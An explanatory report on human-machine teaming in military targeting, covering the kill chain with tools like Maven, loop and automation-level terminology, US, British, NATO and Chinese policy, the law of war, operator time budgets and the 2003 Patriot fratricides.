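# Human-machine teaming in battlefield decisions: who keeps final judgement and how operators are trained with AI tools

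## What is a human-machine team in combat, and where does it make decisions?

Armed forces now use software for much of the work that leads up to an attack. Programs search drone video for vehicles, list them, suggest which aircraft should hit which vehicle, and draft the plan that coordinates the attacks. Official policy still leaves people the decision to use force, so people and machines work on the same task and depend on each other's work.

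A human-machine team is made up of people and AI or automated systems that share a military task, each doing part of the sensing, deciding or acting. The operator is the person who works directly with the system, such as a missile crew member or an intelligence analyst. The commander has authority over the attack and is responsible for it. In *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, Nurkin and Siegel (2023) divide the team into four elements: the human, the machine, the interaction between them, and the interface, meaning the screens and controls. They also want the term to cover software with no physical form. Soldiers mostly interact with AI through programs on a screen, although many people associate "teaming" with a pilot flying alongside a few drones.

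*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter test, requiring a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both sides. In its example, a drone in contested airspace classifies targets without help. The operators' rules limit what the drone may do, and its classifications change what the operators do next. A howitzer does not qualify, because gunners can predict what it will do and it produces no information they must take into account. A fully autonomous system does not qualify either, because nobody takes part after designing it and switching it on. A program that prints a target list and never takes a correction would be a doubtful case. The looser definition includes it and is the one that fits most of the software now in use.

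That software is mostly decision support. A decision-support system recommends or ranks targets, weapons or plans and leaves the action to people. An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. A ship's defensive gun is an autonomous weapon in this sense when it is in automatic mode and fires at any incoming missile its radar detects. A program that tells a planner which of forty radar sites to bomb first is decision support. The two categories differ in who takes the last step, so a decision-support system may still do much of the analysis behind a decision.

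The main working example in 2026 is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the US Department of Defense. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to have computers sort through drone footage. The fullest public account, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a map-based screen that merges many streams of data, 179 of them in the version that the US command for the Middle East was running in 2024. Image-recognition models put yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite or drone video, and people check the labels. A user can pick a target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program. Language-model tools answer questions in plain English and help develop courses of action, which are proposed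 plans for which forces do what, where and when. An assessment that CSIS quotes found that about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war, though the Maven users were in an exercise, not a war. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war in Iran began.

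### One target through the kill chain

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to checking what the strike did. Suppose that during an air campaign, a truck carrying a missile launcher has left its shed and is driving along a road outside a town.

The first step is finding the launcher. An image-recognition program searches satellite pictures and drone video and draws a box around anything that looks like one. There is too much imagery for people to search by eye. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. The operator at this stage is an intelligence analyst, who reviews the boxes. The commander is probably not watching, having decided days earlier where the drones would fly and what they should look for.

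To identify the truck, the software compares its shape with reference images, adds radio intercepts and earlier sightings from the same road, and suggests a label. The analyst accepts the label, corrects it or requests a view from another sensor, because a crane lorry can look like a launcher from above. The commander sets the standard of proof, such as two independent sources for any vehicle near houses.

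The program then tracks the truck from one camera to the next. Its typical mistake is to swap vehicles. When one truck goes under a bridge and a similar one comes out, the box can follow the wrong one. The operator watches for this mistake and for people close to the road. The commander decides whether to use a drone on this truck when another unit also wants that drone.

The machine begins making substantial recommendations when the team chooses a weapon. In the public demonstrations of Maven that CSIS describes, the user compares nearby aircraft and missiles by constraints such as time to strike, distance and fuel. Klare (2026), citing a Pentagon official's presentation, reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven also proposes the direction of attack and the munition. An operator, who at this stage is more likely to be a targeting officer than an analyst, rejects options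 that would fail for reasons missing from the data. The commander weighs what the strike would achieve against the harm it might do and against the other uses for the same aircraft.

The next step is approval. The software can assemble the file and send it to the right office, but the operator presents the case, including any doubts. The commander, or an officer acting with the commander's authority, says yes, no or wait. Final judgement is the authority and the practical ability to approve, refuse or stop a particular use of force. On paper, it is exercised at this step.

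During the strike, software passes the coordinates to the weapon and may steer it. The operator releases the weapon and keeps watching the road. Only some weapons accept a new instruction in flight, so the time the operator or commander has to call off the attack ranges from several minutes to none.

The last step is to assess the result. A program can compare pictures from before and after the strike, and Klare reports that Maven can go through damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. The operator judges whether the wreck is a launcher or a decoy, and the commander decides whether to strike again. An error at this step affects the next round of targeting, because a destroyed launcher mislabeled "still active" becomes the next day's target.

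### The choices that come before approval

By the time the launcher reaches the commander, other people and several programs have already made many decisions, including where to draw the yellow box. Image-recognition models typically give each object a score, and someone has to choose the score above which a box appears. That person is making a military decision, but may not realize it. Suppose there are 10,000 trucks on the roads and 10 of them are launchers (the numbers are invented). At a low cut-off, the program boxes 9 of the launchers and 1% of the other trucks, so analysts have about 109 boxes to check, and roughly one in twelve holds a launcher. At a higher cut-off, it boxes 6 launchers and 0.1% of the other trucks, which leaves only about 16 boxes to check but misses four launchers. The commander can still refuse a bad target, but has no chance to consider the four launchers that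 never reached anyone's screen.

Commanders using Maven can generate target lists by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance, according to Klare. Someone has to turn "strategic importance" into a rule that a computer can apply. In *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, a 2025 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, Peter Layton argues that such rules favour whatever is easy to count. His example is Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected Hamas members in Gaza. He says foot soldiers filled the attack lists because they were quicker to locate than senior commanders, even though the commanders mattered more. This is more an interpretation than a finding, since a deliberate policy of targeting foot soldiers would have produced the same lists.

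Ranking matters more as the number of options grows. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* reports that in a US Air Force experiment in September 2025, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. A crew in a hurry reads only the first few, so the sorting rule largely determines which one it picks. If the program sorts the options for the launcher by time to strike, the first may be a nearby jet with a large bomb. If it sorts them by expected damage to the houses along the road, the first may be a small missile from a drone that needs another twenty minutes. A commander who approves the first option approves a different attack in each case, and may never learn that the other one was available.

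### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control mainly describe the end of this process. A human is in the loop if the system needs their approval for each action, on the loop if they watch the system and can stop it, and out of the loop if no one can intervene in time. This last condition depends as much on time as on equipment, so an operator who has a stop button but only half a second to press it is effectively out of the loop.

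Engineers describe the first two arrangements as consent and veto. Under consent, the machine acts only if a human approves, while under veto it proceeds unless a human objects. The difference matters when the operator does nothing, because of a distraction, a broken radio link or indecision. The launcher then drives away under consent but is destroyed under veto, as is a crane lorry mislabelled as a launcher. Consent therefore tends to fail by letting targets go, which is tolerable for a truck on a road but much less so for a missile heading towards a ship.

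Officers do not all use the loop terms in this way. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs a US Air Force team working on battle management, told SIGNAL Media that a human in the loop takes part in building the decision. With a human on the loop, in his usage, the computer makes all the recommendations and does the triage and the ordering, and the human "will then just make some final decisions". By the standard definition that person is still in the loop, because nothing happens without their approval. Ohlund's usage reflects how much of the thinking the person did before approving, which the standard definition leaves out. But it also means that "human on the loop" in a military document can describe a machine that waits for permission or one that does not, and the reader has to find out which. Ohlund's team has also mapped more than 50 separate decision points in command and control to work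 out which belong to people and which to machines, so no single label for the whole process will fit all of them.

### Levels of automation

Engineers had a finer scale long before the current systems existed. It goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance with a computer doing part of the work. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated it in 2000 in the form that most people now cite. In shortened wording, the ten levels are:

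1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the human.

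Consent is level 5 and veto is level 6. Decision support covers levels 2 to 4, and reaches level 5 when the operator can send the order from the same screen that shows the suggestion. An autonomous weapon works at level 6 or above, so a weapon can be autonomous even with a human on the loop.

A single automation level for a whole system hides differences between its parts, so the 2000 paper divided the work into four functions that can each have their own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In the launcher, acquiring information is close to fully automatic, since the cameras and the detector scan the roads without human input. Analysis is nearly as automatic, with an analyst checking labels. The decision is at about level 3 or 4, where the program ranks the options and a person picks one. The launcher fires only on an order, although the missile then steers itself.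 The detection cut-off belongs to the first two functions, which are the most automated and where the phrase "in the loop" is least informative.

Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Critics object that a single ladder allows automation to rise only as human control falls, when more automation need not mean less control. An operator who no longer has to follow the truck from camera to camera has more time to look at the houses beside the road, and may judge the strike better as a result. Kaushal and colleagues argue that in teams with autonomous parts, automating one link moves the boundary between human and machine work without removing the need for either. Layton argues that designers can and must choose where to put that boundary, and the choice may differ for each function. The program that looks for launchers might search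 without permission, show the analyst its second-best label alongside its first, display the rule it used to sort the weapons, and wait for human approval before any weapon is launched.

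## Who has the final say under military policy and the law of war?

US policy does not require a person to approve each launch. The main rule, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires weapons with autonomous functions to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that fires only with an operator's consent can meet that standard, and so can one that fires unless an operator vetoes it. After a special review, so can a weapon that selects targets when no operator can intervene. The official who led the 2023 revision told Breaking Defense (2023), a defence news site, that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

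### Directive 3000.09 clause by clause

The human-judgment clause requires the people who build a weapon to design it so that human judgment is possible. A separate clause requires those who authorize or operate the weapon to do so with "appropriate care" and within the law of war. Neither clause specifies when someone must decide. An officer who switches a ship's gun to automatic for the next hour, knowing what is in the air around the ship, has arguably exercised judgment over the use of force without seeing any of the missiles the gun will shoot at.

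The glossary defines "failure" at length but has no entry for "appropriate" or "human judgment". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the phrase has never had a clear definition. US officials have defended the loose wording by arguing that the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon, the target and the setting. This is reasonable up to a point, since nobody could approve shots one by one against a salvo of missiles, but the loose wording also makes it very hard to show that a given weapon breaks the rule.

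The requirements around the clause are firmer, and an inspector can check them. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or go back to the operator for more input. The screens must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system does, show the system's status, and give trained operators a clear way to switch functions on and off.

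Much then depends on a weapon's category. The Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. In the example of the truck carrying a missile launcher, a missile that an officer fires at that truck is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself for the last few kilometres. A drone sent to patrol the road and hit any launcher of that model is autonomous. A weapon remains semi-autonomous if software finds, identifies, tracks and ranks the truck and alerts the operator to it, provided the operator keeps control over the selection. The definition sets no minimum for how long the operator looks at the target or how much they know about it.

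Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. In the first review, they check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. In the second, they require a completed legal review and a demonstration that the controls, training and doctrine make that judgment possible. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, kinds of target or operating environment change substantially. The officials approve a type of weapon and a way of using it,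 but have no part in any particular attack.

Four kinds of weapon skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only materiel, meaning equipment and not people;
- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, on the same two conditions;
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, for instance by jamming it.

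The exemptions remove only the senior review. The rules on human judgment, testing and legal review still apply to the first three kinds and the last. Every exemption for an autonomous weapon is limited to materiel targets, so a weapon designed to select people as targets needs the three signatures unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the requirement for "urgent military need". The directive binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad.

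### Why most targeting software falls outside it

The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Maven does not launch weapons, so on an ordinary reading the directive does not cover it. A missile fired at a target Maven proposed is a weapon, but it counts as semi-autonomous because an officer clicked on the target, so it skips the senior review. A program can therefore find a target, rank it first and propose the munition without the three officials examining how it does so. The department's general AI principles, adopted in 2020, do cover such software. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which leaves the same difficulty of deciding what is appropriate, and they do not require a comparable review.

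CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole software-driven kill chain should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would close the gap but create two problems. Three of the Pentagon's busiest officials could not realistically review every update to a program like Maven, and a definition that covered the target list might also cover the underlying map. A narrower duty, such as recording why the program put a target on the list, looks more workable.

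A US Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would keep the words "appropriate levels of human judgment" and attach conditions to them. The Arms Control Association lists the conditions as supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or terminate, fail-safe manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. As of June, both chambers had yet to vote on it.

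### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the one to read. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how he would address the risks if a quick rewrite shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force.

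In his AI acceleration strategy of January 2026, Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. One of the strategy's lead projects is to build AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. The directive does not cover most of this software. The Arms Control Association reports that Hegseth also instructed the department on 9 January to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models.

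The Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September, is meant to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes its purpose as the rapid adoption of autonomous and robotic equipment across the armed forces. The command does not exist yet. An internal memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new combatant command needs legislation, although the memo's two signatories wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. The mission they describe is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems in quantity. It gives nobody a new power to approve attacks,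 but if the command succeeds, reviewers will have many more weapons to assess, or there will be more reasons to request a waiver.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The demand for "any lawful use" soon led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Klare dates Claude's integration into Maven to late 2024. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon proposed contract changes that would remove both limits, and Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without a person, though he acknowledged that such weapons might one day matter for national defence.

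The Pentagon held that the government is responsible for the legality of its operations and must therefore decide how to use the tools it buys. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that US forces depend on, and commanders remain accountable for how their people use AI.

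The two sides were partly arguing about different things. A supplier that could switch off a targeting system in the middle of a battle could veto an operation despite being outside the chain of command, and the Pentagon has good reason to refuse that. But a contract term that excludes one class of weapon gives the supplier no say over any particular strike. Requiring only that use be "lawful" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because no US statute bans fully autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 permits them after review, and the department can rewrite the directive itself. Anthropic was asking for a stricter limit than the government had set for itself.

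Klare reports that by May 2026 the Pentagon had barred Anthropic from serving the military and recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to take over its role. The White House says eight AI companies reached agreements that month for their technology to be used on classified networks. According to an unsigned repost on Puresource News in June, which is weaker evidence, the administration had cancelled all federal contracts with Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" and the company had filed two lawsuits, but officials had still granted a waiver for one of its models, Claude Mythos, at the National Security Agency.

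### Britain, NATO and China

British policy allows much the same flexibility. The current version of JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's rulebook for AI, dates from November 2024. It calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional military education. Its main difference from the American directive is that it covers AI across defence, not only in weapons, so it applies to a target-ranking program. An earlier policy paper, *Ambitious, safe, responsible* (2022), promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The paper accepts either supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand, so a British officer who sets the limits could satisfy the policy hours before the weapon finds a target.

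NATO's shorter principles, as The Cove quotes them, require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, but leave each member to decide what that means in practice. In September 2025, 42 states told the UN talks that they favoured "meaningful human control". This sounds stricter because the control has to be real, but those states would still have to agree on how to judge whether it is.

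China set out its position most fully in a 2022 working paper for the same talks. The paper distinguishes unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, has no human control at any point in its task, cannot be stopped once started, attacks indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. The definition is usually read as requiring all five features, so a working stop button is enough to take a system out of the category. Few armed forces would want a weapon that météets the full definition. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend it at any time. The paper therefore supports a ban but leaves China free to build almost anything now in development.

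### What the law of war requires of the person deciding

All these policies assume that the law of war applies, and that law places duties on people, not their equipment. Its fullest statement is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Britain, China and Russia are parties to it. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. It accepts the basic duties described here as binding custom, but not every detail of the text.

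Article 48 sets out the duty of distinction, which requires those fighting to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian and military objects, and to attack only military targets. Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks. Under its rule of proportionality, these include any attack whose expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 sets out the precautions that follow from these rules. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and not launch an attack if they expect the harm to be excessive. If it later becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive, the attack must stop.

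For the officer who has the launcher's file on the screen, verification means asking whether this truck is a launcher. The program's label is evidence that it is, and as with a scout's report, the law does not forbid relying on it. But the officer needs grounds for trusting the label on this kind of vehicle in this kind of place, and must make a further check if one is practicable, such as sending the drone for another pass or looking at the date of the underlying record. Klare reports that an out-of-date record seems to have contributed to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

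Proportionality assessments are harder to delegate to a program. A program may estimate how many people are in houses near a target, but the military advantage of a strike depends on the commander's plan. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire at a crowded port brings a far greater advantage than destroying one that has used its last missile. The officer has to weigh the expected civilian harm against that advantage. The legal test is what was reasonable to expect before the strike, regardless of its actual results.

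The time available affects which checks are "feasible" under article 57. Britain and several other states read the word as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so a missile crew with ten seconds to act has to do little checking. The duty is less clear when a headquarters creates the shortage of time itself by approving targets at a pace that leaves a minute for each. The better reading is that choosing the pace is part of planning the attack, because if pace alone could excuse missing checks, any army could reduce its duty by buying faster software. By the same reasoning, article 57 may also apply to the officer who set the detection cut-off or the sorting rule, since it covers planners as well as whoever gives the order, but this is an argument rather than settled law.

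When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack falls only on those with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so. This condition is close to this report's definition of final judgement. It also means that an operator whose screen shows too little to reveal a mistake, or whose stop button works too late, may have no duty to stop the attack. In that case, responsibility moves back to the people who planned the attack that way.

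### The UN talks after November 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority at the November 2026 review conference in Geneva backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The text weakened during the week. By Thursday, it included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". By early Saturday, the "protocol" had become "an instrument", and the last revision replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

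The conference closed just before five in the morning on 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is not settled. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, attributes the collapse to Russia, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also names the United States. In Løvold's chronology, which fits both accounts, the two countries weakened the text together, and Russia refused the word "negotiate" on the last night. Either country can still veto a binding text within the convention. States that want one sooner would have to negotiate it elsewhere, without the countries whose weapons most concern them.

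### Nuclear launch

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of verification. The Senate committee's draft would make the principle US law by barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it omits a separate proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting.

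The omission matters because a human decision can rest on a machine's mistake. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes a CNN report that US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship during the Iran war based on an "entirely false" intelligence report, which an analyst had produced with AI. Aircraft were already in the air when someone found the error. People made every decision in that episode, so a rule about who may order a launch would not have affected it.

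| Rule | Who must decide | What counts as deciding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators; three senior officials approve most new types of autonomous weapon | Using "appropriate" judgment over force, with no need to approve each target |
| British AI policy, including JSP 936 | A person whose role suits the context | Supervising live, or setting the weapon's limits beforehand |
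| NATO principles | People who bear clear responsibility | Left to member states |
| China's 2022 paper | People able to suspend the weapon | Keeping control, including the ability to stop it |
| Additional Protocol I, article 57 | Whoever plans or decides on the attack | Verifying the target, choosing the means, weighing the harm, and stopping if the facts change |
| UN mandate of November 2026 | Not settled | Not settled |
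| US-China statement of 2024 | A human | Deciding to use nuclear weapons; the analysis behind the decision is not covered |

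## What can a person still decide when there are only seconds?

Under Britain's interpretation of the law of war, a person has a duty to stop an attack only if they can do so in practice. In air defence, they may have only a few seconds to act, and a simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how many.

### A time budget

The time available is the distance at which a radar first detects a threat, divided by the threat's closing speed. Machines use part of it. The radar needs several sweeps to confirm that something is there, the computer classifies the object and puts it on a screen, and the defensive shot has to fly out and meet it. The operator gets what remains:

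human time = distance ÷ closing speed − (detection + classification + display + defensive shot)

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 24 km away, closing at 800 metres a second. (All the numbers here are invented.) The missile will arrive in 30 seconds. Detection takes 4 seconds, classification 3, display 1 and the defensive shot 12, which leaves the operator 10 seconds to decide. If an operator needs 8 seconds to read the screen, check one other source and approve, the system can wait for approval.

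If clutter from the waves hides the missile until it is 20 km away, the operator has 5 seconds. Consent will often come too late, so a sensible commander switches to veto, which lets the system fire unless the operator stops it. If the operator needs 4 seconds to notice a clear sign of error and press stop, they can still use the veto, with 1 second to spare. If the missile stays hidden until 18 km, the operator has only 2.5 seconds, which is too little time to use it.

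A drone flying at 50 metres a second leaves a person far more time to decide, even if the machines need 40 seconds because a small drone is hard to tell from a bird. But radars often detect small drones late, and drones may come in large numbers.

| Threat | Detected at | Time to impact | Machine time | Left for the operator | Control that works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile | 24 km | 30 s | 20 s | 10 s | Consent |
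| Missile | 20 km | 25 s | 20 s | 5 s | Veto |
| Missile | 18 km | 22.5 s | 20 s | 2.5 s | Veto in name only |
| One drone | 6 km | 120 s | 40 s | 80 s | Consent |
| One drone | 2.5 km | 50 s | 40 s | 10 s | Consent |
| 40 drones together | 6 km | 120 s | 40 s | 2 s each | Veto in name only |

Another kilometre of detection range adds 1.25 seconds of warning against the missile and 20 seconds against the drone. Better sensors can therefore keep a person in charge of shooting at drones, but they help much less against fast missiles.

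### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Crews do not always use the time they have well. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles, shot down two allied jets, and in one case they had about a minute to think. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if the crew approves, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless the crew stops it.

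In the early hours of 23 March, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, appeared on their display. It seemed to be coming straight at the battery, and the crew fired. The object was a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, and both airmen aboard died.

Several things had already gone wrong before the symbol appeared. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the descending jet met them. The jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, a transponder that answers a coded radio query, had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave the crew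 no warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had taught them about generic threats but not how to spot false alarms. The British investigators concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The crew may also have had longer than they believed. A news report held by the AI Incident Database puts the Tornado about 16 miles from the battery, "one minute's flying time". To cover that distance in a minute, the jet would have had to fly at roughly 1,500 km/h, which is implausibly fast for a jet coming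 in to land. The estimate fits the missile the crew thought they saw better than the real aircraft. US Central Command found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The Army trained crews to fire early because missing a real missile could kill far more people than shooting down a friendly aircraft. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) put the possible toll at thousands of deaths for a missed missile and fewer than ten for a friendly aircraft. If the numbers are 1,000 and 10, firing saves lives on average when the chance that the threat is real is above about 1%. But this reasoning applies to a ballistic missile aimed at a city or a large camp, while an anti-radiation missile threatens a radar and the few people near it. If a hit would kill ten people and a mistaken shot two, firing saves lives on average only when the chance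 is above about 17%.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile, but there were no casualties (Ding, 2024, *Machine Failing*).

The other fatal accident happened on 2 April near Karbala. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, gives the most detailed inside account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so batteries kept their launchers on standby while staying in automatic mode. Then the system falsely detected a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker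 searched for the missile but found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

According to Central Command, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident because they agreed, and the centre then ordered the launch. The two accounts disagree on whether anyone meant to fire. Ding attributes the false track to a "ghost", which Patriot radars could produce when they operated close together and tracked the same aircraft. If so, the batteries' agreement was weak evidence of a missile, because the same interference had misled both.

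The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, all successes or probable successes, amid some 41,000 coalition flights. The two mistaken shots at friendly aircraft amounted to about one per 20,000 flights, but they were also two of only 11 engagements. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a very accurate classifier will raise a good share of its alarms over friendly aircraft. The board concluded that a "largely automatic" way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war, and it recommended giving operators more control.

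### What supervising the machine did to the crews

Hawley traces the trouble to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. Engineers adapted it from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where it made sense to automate the battle. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where many objects are hard to identify, and its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement. The Army initially told crews not to use that mode. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to rely on the mode while reducing its crews' experience and training.

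Operators thus became monitors, a job that Hawley thinks people do very badly. An Army general described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". During the quiet hours, operators lose track of what is in the sky and why the computer has labelled it as it has, so they have to catch up when they have the least time. After long runs of correct labels, they also come to believe that checking is unnecessary, and their unaided skills fade. In the time budget, an operator who must first work out what is going on may need 30 seconds, while an alert one needs 8. Operators then consent by reflex. Hawley calls an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

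*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supports this. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the wrong target. The Tornado shootdown was probably one of these, since the Patriot crew launched the missile, according to the British account.

Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he is hardly a neutral witness, but the British investigators and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system. Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because the IFF failures left them little time or information to overrule the computer. The Tornado case supports both men, because a short delay would probably have saved the jet, but the crew was cut off from the wider air picture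 and had no particular reason to delay.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Each shot then needed approval from outside the Army, and a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for that. In effect, this took Patriot out of the fight, though by luck no more missiles came. The Army has since taught crews to question the computer's labels, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

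### Patriot and Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis, which tracks aircraft and missiles and guides a warship's defensive missiles, can do much the same as Patriot, including firing on its own unless someone halts it. Crews can switch on its automatic functions separately or together. These functions query transponders within a chosen area, assign identities, remove clutter from the screen, warn of threats and fire at them. A crew can therefore automate the sorting of contacts and still fire manually. Patriot also allows this, but CSET finds that the Army and Navy used the two systems very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy has several qualified sailors work on identifying an air contact and warns in its training material that IFF can fail.

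The contrast weakens when time is short. A 1991 Navy manual quoted by CSET tells crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that does not answer an IFF query, but if there is no time for this, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". Aegis crews have also shot down the wrong aircraft, including an Iranian airliner that USS Vincennes destroyed in 1988 although its computer had the right data, and a US Navy jet that a cruiser shot down in December 2024.

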